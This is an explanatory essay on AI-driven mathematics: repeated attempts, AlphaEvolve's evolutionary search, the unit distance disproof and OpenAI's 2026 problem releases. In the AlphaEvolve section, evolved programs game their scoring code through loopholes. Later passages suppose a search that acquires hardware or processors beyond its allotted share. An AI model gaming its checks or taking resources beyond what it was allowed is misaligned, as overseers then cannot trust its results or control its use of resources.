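Saving results helps enormously when steps are unreliable or numerous, but hardly at all when a good model attempts a short proof. Better models therefore need to save less. If a system saves nothing, raising q, the chance that a step succeeds, from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the expected number of step attempts for a ten-step proof by a factor of about five million.

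A model that reasons at length in one run still has its earlier steps in the text it has written, so after a mistake it can return to the last step that seems sound. Longer thinking therefore works partly like saving results, as long as the run lasts and the model can tell sound steps from bad ones.

The n/q formula applies whoever saves the results and wherever they are kept. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a simple case. Liam Price, who works on Erdős problems with AI, asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the draft to a fresh instance to check, and repeats this until the draft looks workable. Only the text passes from one instance to the next, and Price himself keeps the work going from day to day.

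Published papers and Lean libraries can store results for people and models that have never worked together. In September 2026, OpenAI released a preprint about colouring the plane in a public collection that also contains Lean code. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) used a theorem and a proof template from that preprint to prove a new result about points that avoid unit distances. Claude, a competitor's model, supplied the observation that part of the older argument carried over, and GPT audited the manuscript. No agent had to pursue a goal in the weeks between the two papers, as long as the preprint stayed available.

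### Choosing what to prove

The figure of 100 tries assumes that somebody has given the system the ten right lemmas. Suppose instead that ten lemmas look equally promising at each of the ten stages, that only one of them leads to the theorem, and that the system can't tell which until the end. There are then 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ lemmas to consider, again about 11 billion. If good judgment narrows each choice to two lemmas, the number falls to 2,046.

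Before working on a lemma, a planner estimates how much it would help prove the theorem. Lean doesn't help with this estimate, because its kernel accepts any true lemma with a valid proof, whether or not it is useful. But a model can make these estimates within a single run, like the choices in Gwern's examples.

A model can do worse with a bad plan than with no plan. Hongxun Wu, a researcher at OpenAI, says in the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem* that he sometimes got worse results when he split a problem into smaller ones than when he gave the model the whole question. He thinks his own ideas about how to divide the problem got in the way. If so, he had chosen the wrong n steps in the formula.

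Some steps, such as new definitions, are also hard to check in isolation. An informal proof of a lemma can be checked, but less reliably than a formal one. If each of ten accepted steps has an independent 5 percent chance of containing an error, the whole proof has only about a 60 percent chance of being sound.

Some steps in a proof can't begin until earlier ones are finished. With q = 0.1, a thousand copies of a model trying the same step will almost certainly complete it in one round, but ten steps that build on each other still take ten rounds. Once each step is almost certain to succeed in one round, more hardware helps only if it explores other routes. In the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, acquiring more hardware during the search would make sense only if the machine had a vast number of routes left to try and no good way to choose among them.

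### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal distances equal 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* illustrates this with the number 65, which equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, every point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance exactly 1.

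Choosing such numbers carefully gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The term C/log log n approaches zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed, although the best proven upper bound was on the order of n^(4/3).

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that staff asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. The model could browse the web and run code, much as in an ordinary ChatGPT session, but no scaffold steered it through different proof strategies.

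Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) state in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. People therefore chose the problem and started the run, while the model chose the method.

Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced them with larger systems of algebraic integers, which form grids in spaces of higher and higher dimension, and projected the points back down to the plane. In the version by Alon and colleagues, a number f grows with the dimension while two constants A and B stay fixed, with B greater than A. The construction has at most Aᶠ points, and twice the number of unit pairs is at least Bᶠ. Hence

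2 × (unit pairs) ≥ (points)^(log B / log A)

The exponent is above 1 and doesn't shrink as the number of points grows, which Erdős had thought impossible. It exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the worked example, but Will Sawin of Princeton found a version with an exponent of 1.014.

Much of the work was already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 that suitable infinite towers of number systems exist, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument in 2007 for a different purpose. In the table's terms, earlier mathematicians had completed and saved many of the steps, and the remaining work was to choose the right ones and combine them.

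Sawin explains in his comments why that was hard. The natural halfway step is to replace the Gaussian integers with one richer system and keep that system fixed. Done carefully, this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks. The bound improves only when the systems keep growing. So a mathematician could have checked the halfway step, found it correct and seen no reason to go on. An evolutionary search that scored candidates by their exponent would also have found no improvement at that step.

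Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He thought of letting them grow, but saw that as "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

Arul Shankar, another of the mathematicians, reports that most of the model's reasoning instead went into looking for counterexamples. The model moved quickly through many ideas and worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. That is what planning within a run should look like, though the outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning.

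Other people built on the saved result after its publication. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) lists Sawin's explicit bound, a MathOverflow discussion and two public datasets certifying explicit bounds, all of which had appeared by June 6. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture.

### How often the model succeeded

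After the proof passed its checks, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem at different levels of test-time compute, the computation used while answering. The success rate rose with compute and reached nearly 50 percent at the highest level, according to the researchers on the OpenAI Podcast. If each run independently has a 50 percent chance of success, two runs produce at least one proof 75 percent of the time, and five runs do so 97 percent of the time. A few long runs are therefore enough for this problem, without thousands of attempts or an agent that works for months.

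Whether one long run beats many short ones depends on how fast the chance of a proof grows with the length of the run. Suppose a short run has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a proof and a run 100 times as long has a 50 percent chance. A hundred independent short runs take the same total running time but have only a 9.5 percent chance of finding at least one proof. But if the chance reaches 50 percent only in a run 1,000 times as long, 1,000 short runs take the same total time and have a 63 percent chance.

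*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) splits the problem into discovery (finding an approach) and execution (carrying it out). Fresh runs sample approaches well because each can try a different one. The paper cites evidence that a model explores less when it keeps extending its earlier work, which can give parallel attempts an advantage. Execution needs longer reasoning because the argument still has to be completed after the idea is found. In Shankar's account of the unit distance run, one long attempt included both phases.

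Success curves of this kind are easy to misread. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the chart that OpenAI published for its earlier o1 model, which plots compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last, even though it looks like steady progress. A success rate near one half on one problem is also of little use for predicting the budget that a harder problem would need.

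How the problem was chosen also matters. OpenAI measured the success rate on this problem because its model had already solved it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the price of each attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much on average.

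Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard adds that the announcement doesn't show all the times AI produced a false proof. People have to spend time checking these, since the formula for repeated attempts gives only the chance that at least one proof is correct and doesn't identify which. OpenAI's staff mathematicians were sceptical of the unit distance proof until they had spent about a day looking for a mistake and found none.

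### A public model and a small hint

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available model GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* examines the transcript and finds that Ma gave the model few hints. Ma told it that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas, and asked it to expand on one.

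The essay argues that OpenAI's result could reflect more searching or better prompts as much as a more capable model, because nobody had first tested older models in the same way. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Both can be right, since a better model and a hint each raise p.

In his comments for Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, suggests a way to measure such help. He considers the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the string has k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ strings.

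The prompt "Look for a counterexample" nominally carries one bit of information, since the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers counts it as more because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. Someone who gave the conjecture a 5 percent chance of being false would gain about 4.3 bits from the prompt. If Ma then chose one of four ideas, that would add two more bits. On those assumed figures, a system that had to guess both blindly would need about 80 times as many attempts. The essay's author points out that software could supply the same prompts and pursue every idea in turn.

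Anthropic staff reported another reproduction with the company's Claude Mythos model, using a method that drew on saved results. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated instances worked on the problem, one instance summarised their ideas, and further instances started from the summary. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model but reportedly found OpenAI's route too.

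Gowers guesses that the full string of hints for the unit distance problem is fairly short. He thinks the string for Guth and Katz's work on the related distinct distances problem would be quite a bit longer, because their proof used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He calls this wild speculation. Each extra bit doubles the length of a blind search, so twenty more would make it about a million times longer. A model could avoid that increase only if its guesses about where to look were much better than chance.

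## What does an evolutionary search such as AlphaEvolve do, and where does it stop?

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described the best-known evolutionary search, a system they built at Google DeepMind.

### The loop

AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs, so someone first has to turn the mathematical question into code. For example, the question might be what is the largest number of edges a graph on 50 vertices can have if it contains no triangles and no cycles of length four.

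1. A person writes a scoring program and a starting program. The scoring program runs a candidate and returns a number. Here it would count the edges of the candidate's graph and subtract something for every forbidden triangle or cycle. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. The person also marks the parts of the code that may change, and can add advice or research papers.
2. The scaffold picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. It follows a fixed sampling rule that favours good programs but keeps some variety.
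3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit to the parent. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The scaffold applies the edit and runs the scoring program on the result. The user can set cheap tests that weed out bad candidates before the expensive ones start.
5. Promising candidates go into the database with their scores, where later prompts can draw on them.
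6. The scaffold repeats steps 2 to 5 until the compute budget runs out.

A person defines success and sets the budget, and fixed code selects which candidates survive. The model decides only how to change the program it is given. It keeps no memory between calls, so everything that persists is in the database. An optional feature gives the model slightly more control by letting it suggest instructions for its own future prompts, which the scaffold evolves in a second database.

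For most mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search method rather than a program that builds the object directly. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to a model can therefore produce a program that searches millions of candidates with little compute. The methods that score best early on tend to make large gains from a random start, while later ones refine an object that is already nearly perfect.

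AlphaEvolve can build on a partial success, but only when a program can measure how good that success is. Tao, who had already helped to test AlphaEvolve, complained in March 2026 about AI systems that can't build on partial successes.

### Records and preparation

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, always starting from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. One improvement concerned the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the most equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping.

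In November 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. The system rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper also lists the problems on which the system fell short. People chose these problems because they could be restated as a number to raise or lower, so the success rates are weak evidence about open problems in general.

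Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average, which is very little for research mathematics. But that figure doesn't account for what the user already knows. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

In one of their experiments, a short hint saved a long search, to use Gowers's terms. A Nikodym set in a finite plane is a set of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. In a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later reached the full amount.

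*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system did with an earlier request. A few hours of preparation is enough when mathematicians already agree on the quantity to improve, as they do for most packing problems.

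The computation can be cheap. Georgiev and colleagues spent a few dollars running the cheapest model many times and beat the published bound for a problem about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself. But that model couldn't find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. The method also doesn't depend on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

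Evolutionary searches in 2026 also targeted objects that a program can score. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) looked for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect the fragile data in a quantum computer. Its five campaigns took about 1,650 iterations, 140 hours and $400 in model fees. Each iteration took about five minutes, so the search required no long chain of thought from any model. One campaign used a mix of three models instead of a single fast one, and it added nothing to what the other campaigns found.

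### Why the score has to rise gradually

The loop works by keeping candidates that are slightly better than their parents. If every candidate scores zero until one solves the whole problem, the loop has no basis for choosing between them, and the search is no better than the repeated independent attempts described in the previous section.

Georgiev and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a puzzle where every cylinder must touch every other. The search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch. Under the obvious score, two cylinders that nearly touch count no more than two that are far apart.

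A finer score can also mislead. Some evolved programs exploited loopholes, for example by meeting a condition only at the sample points the scoring program tested, when the condition was supposed to hold everywhere. The researchers had to redesign the scoring until the only way to score well was to solve the problem.

AlphaEvolve is good at finding objects, but an object can settle a universal statement such as the Riemann hypothesis only by refuting it. A search for a counterexample could score each nontrivial zero by its distance from the critical line, but all those computed so far are on the line and would score zero.

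Another way to set up the Riemann hypothesis comes from Bertil Nyman and Arne Beurling, who showed in the 1950s that it is true exactly when combinations of certain simple functions can come as close as one likes to a constant function. The remaining distance is a smooth score, and an evolutionary search could presumably keep reducing it. But reaching a distance of one millionth would not prove the hypothesis, because the claim is that the distance can be made smaller than any positive number. A graded score is therefore not enough unless a good score is itself a result, as a new sphere arrangement is, or a theorem leads from the score to the general statement.

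Such theorems exist for some problems. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find finite structures that strengthen results on how hard certain optimisation problems are to solve even approximately. These results are universal statements because they apply to every efficient algorithm. Researchers already knew how to turn a suitable finite structure into a hardness result, so AlphaEvolve could improve the theorem by improving the structure. Nobody had such a conversion for the Riemann hypothesis.

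Georgiev and colleagues found a similar limit. They reported that AlphaEvolve was excellent at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They wrote that it is "likely not the right tool" for problems that need deep new insights.

### Two results about multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication shows both sides of this boundary. A matrix is a square grid of numbers, and the schoolbook method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list his seven products, two of which are

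p₄ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is one entry of the answer. The other three entries are also sums and differences of the seven products. The trick still works when the entries are themselves 2-by-2 matrices, so multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

For 56 years nobody found a scheme of this reusable kind with fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary real or complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found one with 48. It started from a standard optimiser, a program that adjusts a trial scheme to reduce its error. The scoring program ran each evolved optimiser from several random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications reached and how many starts reached that number. An optimiser that reached 49 more often than its parent therefore scored higher even without setting a record, so the search could build on small improvements.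 Rounding the numbers in the scheme to whole or half values made it exact. The winning optimiser was produced from the original by 15 successive edits.

The same paper lists improved schemes for 13 other matrix sizes. For 3-by-3 matrices, AlphaEvolve matched the record of 23 multiplications, but the search couldn't establish whether 23 was the minimum, which nobody knew at the time.

A small scheme also speeds up large multiplications, because one can cut a large matrix into blocks and apply the scheme again inside each block. With 48 multiplications per 4-by-4 step, the time T(n) for n-by-n matrices satisfies

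T(n) = 48 · T(n/4) + O(n²), so T(n) grows like n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.79

Strassen's scheme multiplies n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows as about n^2.81. By 2024, mathematicians had used more abstract methods to lower the exponent to about 2.371. The 48-multiplication scheme was therefore far from the record for large matrices, although it was a record for its size.

In general, a scheme that multiplies k-by-k matrices with r multiplications gives the exponent log r / log k. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest value that such schemes can approach. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, which combines two claims:

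- However small a margin one picks, some scheme has an exponent within that margin of 9/4.
- No scheme of any size has an exponent below 9/4, so a k-by-k scheme always needs at least k^(9/4) multiplications.

A search could in principle provide evidence for the first claim, one scheme at a time, but it can't establish the second. For k = 4 the bound is about 22.6, so every 4-by-4 scheme needs at least 23 multiplications. If AlphaEvolve ran forever without finding a scheme with 22 multiplications, that would not show that none exists, even for this one size.

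Scoring proofs by the exponent they establish would not have helped much, because every known proof would have received the same, lowest possible score. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that earlier lower bounds had the form of a constant times n², such as 2.5n². All of them establish an exponent of 2, which is obvious because the answer has n² entries.

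The actual proof is by contradiction. In Maier's account, it starts from the assumption that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. That algorithm could then be used to compress certain networks repeatedly. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and each node handles at most three bits. A separate theorem limits how far such networks can be compressed. Repeated compression would take them past that limit, so the algorithm can't exist. Most of the 111 pages deal with the compression step.

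### How OpenAI's model produced the proof

In late September, OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics included an upper bound just below 2.258 on the matrix multiplication exponent, and on October 2 the company released a bound of 9/4 for complex numbers. The proof used Strassen's general theory of such problems and no record-breaking small scheme. Several mathematicians soon found different proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an algorithm that achieves the bound. Three of them also showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4, which suggested that 9/4 might be the true value, though another method might still have done better. The matching lower bound appeared on November 24.

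*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists the October bound among the results of an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the results released that month took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. These figures describe the release as a whole, so the bound on ω could have taken much more work.

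Less is known about the November proof. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, attributes it to an unnamed internal model, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to know the prompt, the budget or whether a scaffold was involved. Faisal also reports that the theorem about lists of different words answered a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s. Nobody had asked the model to prove this theorem, and OpenAI didn't notice the connection until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. If this account is right, the model probably chose the subproblem itself, since a person who had planned the proof around it would likely have recognised its importance. That would be freedom of method within a run, but we still wouldn't know how long the run was or who set its budget.

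The proof's correctness is better documented. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which two separate checkers accepted.

### Adding a proof checker

Georgiev and colleagues tried to get from examples to theorems by connecting AlphaEvolve to two other Google systems. Their test case was finding small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. They scored each program on many large primes at once, to favour constructions that might work for all of them.

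In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a reasoning system, then proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, translated the proof into Lean. The gain over the previous record was tiny, but the theorem covers infinitely many primes, and no person had to prove it.

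In four dimensions, however, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the mathematicians had to check the argument by hand. Even the three-dimensional theorem describes only one family of sets. It doesn't show that smaller Kakeya sets are impossible, and the search can't prove a lower bound of that sort.

The search could instead evolve proofs, with Lean as the scoring program. But Lean would give full marks to a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis and zero to everything else. Partial credit for proofs with fewer gaps would invite the kind of loophole that Georgiev and colleagues had to close, because a candidate could move the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma and count as having a single gap. A language model could judge which unfinished proofs look promising, and AlphaEvolve already allows models to grade qualities that are hard to score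 with a program. The search would then be only as good as the model's mathematical judgment, and unreliable answers from cheap models were another source of loopholes.

Proof checking therefore makes the results trustworthy and gives the search reliable lemmas to save, but it doesn't provide a graded score that shows which failed attempts are closer to a proof. A model that can write general proofs needs such a score less. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, and most of the rest were general proofs.

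### Is a loop that runs for months an agent?

A search that runs for months resembles a research program in its duration and stored results, but the scaffold is what runs for months. The scaffold could use a different model for each call without interrupting the search.

Control over means is more mixed. The model can rewrite the search method completely, and an optional feature lets it influence its own prompts. It can't change the score, the time each candidate gets or the total budget. Georgiev and colleagues describe letting AlphaEvolve choose its own settings as a future step towards autonomy. The system has saved Google computing power by finding a better way to schedule jobs in its data centres, but it did so because engineers had set it that task.

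The loop only optimizes a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes months of work in which the experts, rather than the loop, kept revisiting and revising the research goal.

A loop with so little agency could still acquire resources if it were badly set up. If a candidate program used more processors than its allotted share, it would probably score better, and the scaffold would keep it and show it to the model as an example to build on. This could happen without any model having the goal of getting more hardware. The loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues found spread in the same way, because programs were selected only by their score.

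## What have single prompts with a fixed budget solved?

An evolutionary search needs a score that rises gradually, and most deep problems don't have one. Most of the results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 came from a simpler setup that doesn't need one, in which an agent received a single problem in a single prompt and worked until it stopped. This setup is close to fixed-budget question answering, and its results are the strongest evidence so far that a deep problem doesn't require a long-running agent.

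### The October release

OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. It says almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI can't have used a team of 10,000 agents on each problem, as it did for an earlier result.

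The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) explains that OpenAI grouped its 722 manuscripts into 372 sets, which can include a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. Some accounts instead give 377 results or 706 papers, probably because OpenAI kept editing the collection. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and one of the papers is dated the day after the release.

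OpenAI counts about 63 percent of the 372 problems (roughly 234) as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 156 of the problems, or about 42 percent. OpenAI promised to add more.

Many of the problems were important. Leech and colleagues compared the release with a list of 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most significant in mathematics, and found 90 of them in the release. They judged at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal.

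### What the average leaves open

OpenAI's three-hour figure is an average amount of compute, so it doesn't show how long any run lasted. If the average covers all 372 results, they used about 1,100 hours in total, and at most 37 of them could have used 30 hours or more. A single result could still have used 720 hours, a month of compute, if the others averaged about one hour each.

At least one result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, according to the company, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used far more than three hours of compute. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which means that the error in the prime count can't grow much faster than x^(7/8). Earlier mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The Riemann hypothesis would lower the limit from 7/8 to 1/2. Of all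 the results in the release, this one is closest to the problem in Minsky's story.

Some of the results also depend on others. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper that settles it uses two new theorems from elsewhere in the release, and four other papers cite the theorem about zeta zeros. A figure of three hours for one paper would not count the work on the theorems it borrows. Unless a single run produced all the connected papers, a person or a scaffold must have carried theorems from one run to another. Carrying them over, like reusing other saved results, doesn't require an agent with a lasting goal.

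### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the proofs in the release settles a question that had divided computer scientists for more than twenty years. A unique game is a list of constraints on variables, each of which can take one of k values. Every constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one of them leaves exactly one value for the other. With seven possible values, 0 to 6, and arithmetic that wraps around at 7, a small game might be

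x₁ − x₂ = 3, x₂ − x₃ = 5, x₁ − x₃ = 2

The first two constraints add up to x₁ − x₃ = 1, so no values satisfy all three, though any two can be satisfied together.

When every constraint can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find. An algorithm can guess a value for x₁, work out the values the constraints force on the other variables, and try another value if a contradiction appears. This takes at most k guesses for each connected group of variables. But if even 1 percent of the constraints have to fail, the method no longer works, because nobody knows which ones to ignore.

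In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that no fast method can avoid this difficulty. For any small numbers ε and δ, he proposed, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two types of game:

- games where some choice of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints
- games where no choice satisfies more than a share δ.

NP-hard means a fast algorithm for this task would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

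The conjecture matters because of what it implies about approximation. In the Max Cut problem, for example, the aim is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s by Michel Goemans and David Williamson first represents each point by an arrow of length 1, and then separates the arrows with a random plane through their common origin. If the arrows at the two ends of a link form an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π. The relaxed problem that the method solves first, which is never worse than the true optimum, credits that link with (1 − cos θ)/2. For every angle,

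θ/π ≥ 0.878 · (1 − cos θ)/2

so on average the method achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible cut. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that it has the same consequence for a whole range of optimization problems, because it rules out even a slight improvement on the standard method.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She had always believed the conjecture, but many of her colleagues doubted it, so the model couldn't rely on a consensus about the answer.

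A hardness proof of this kind typically represents each value by a long string of symbols, called a codeword, and checks the string by reading only a few positions. The check must accept a valid codeword even if it contains some noise, and reject strings that are far from valid. Moshkovitz reports that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than using either of the codes familiar from earlier work. She had expected a more natural code to work, and still suspects that one would. The paper also proves the hardness of Max Cut and many related problems without relying on the conjecture.

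Tao argues that the deepest problems need new mathematics. The new code, together with the proof that it works, is new mathematics, though on a much smaller scale than a new theory. Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI to make sense of it. The proof has a Lean certificate, so its correctness can be checked even though the paper is hard to read.

Most of what we know about the compute and the prompt comes from OpenAI's description of the release as a whole. The timeline adds little. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumours of an OpenAI proof on September 11. The paper is dated September 23, so the model may have found the proof almost two weeks earlier. If this proof came from the standard procedure, one run was enough to invent the code and prove that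 it works.

Another paper with the same date proves L = BPL, which means that a computer with very little memory, only about enough to keep track of its place in the input, can't solve more problems by using random coin flips. Aaronson says that nobody seriously doubted this, though a whole community of researchers was trying to prove it. The model also solved a problem that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, about building quantum operations with the help of a classical lookup table. Most experts had expected the opposite answer. How these two results were produced is documented no better than how the Unique Games proof was.

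### The steps before October

In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. The conjecture says that in any network without a bridge, one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. A bridge is a link whose removal would cut the network into more pieces. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, because each edge borders two faces. The problem is hard because networks in general have no faces.

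The prompt asked for up to 64 parallel agents and at least eight hours of work. It also told the model not to give up, an instruction that Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* treats as the key to its success. Running 64 agents for eight hours uses about three weeks of machine time. This was a team of agents, but the prompt fixed its goal and maximum size in advance.

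A few words in the prompt supplied at least some of the persistence that Soares thinks long tasks require, and the task didn't require that persistence to last beyond the proof.

On August 1 an internal version of OpenAI's next model, Astra, produced ten results that people had sought for years. They include hardness results for a problem behind some modern encryption, and the first example of a non-sofic group, a type of algebraic structure that mathematicians had not known to exist. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes how the results affected him. He had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the problems, which concerns how much harder a game becomes for two players with quantum links when they must win many rounds at once.

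OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, understood the company to mean less than $2,000 for each problem. Each solution therefore cost about $200 by the paper's figure, or less than $2,000 by Willison's. Either amount would pay a mathematician for at most a few weeks.

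OpenAI's figure doesn't include the write-up, which took a lot of work after the model had found the ideas. People turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized them in Lean.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that the public version of Anthropic's Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. If so, those results didn't require a special scaffold at OpenAI. However, whoever set up the test already knew that an AI could solve these ten problems, which saves a great deal of searching.

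### How many problems failed?

Shortly after the August release, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour from a mathematician's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2 percent. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed the model had failed to solve other major problems, but said the company had spent little on each.

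For October, OpenAI reported that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on about 9 percent and fully solved about 6 percent. If failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones, each published result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute, or very roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The true cost may be higher, because a run that finds a proof can stop early, while a failing run often continues to its limit. It is also unclear how many times the model attempted each problem.

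Success rates depend heavily on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues recall that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent, which was presumably for a different set of problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) argues that one must weight problems by importance, since some of the Erdős problems that OpenAI announced as solved in 2025 were very obscure.

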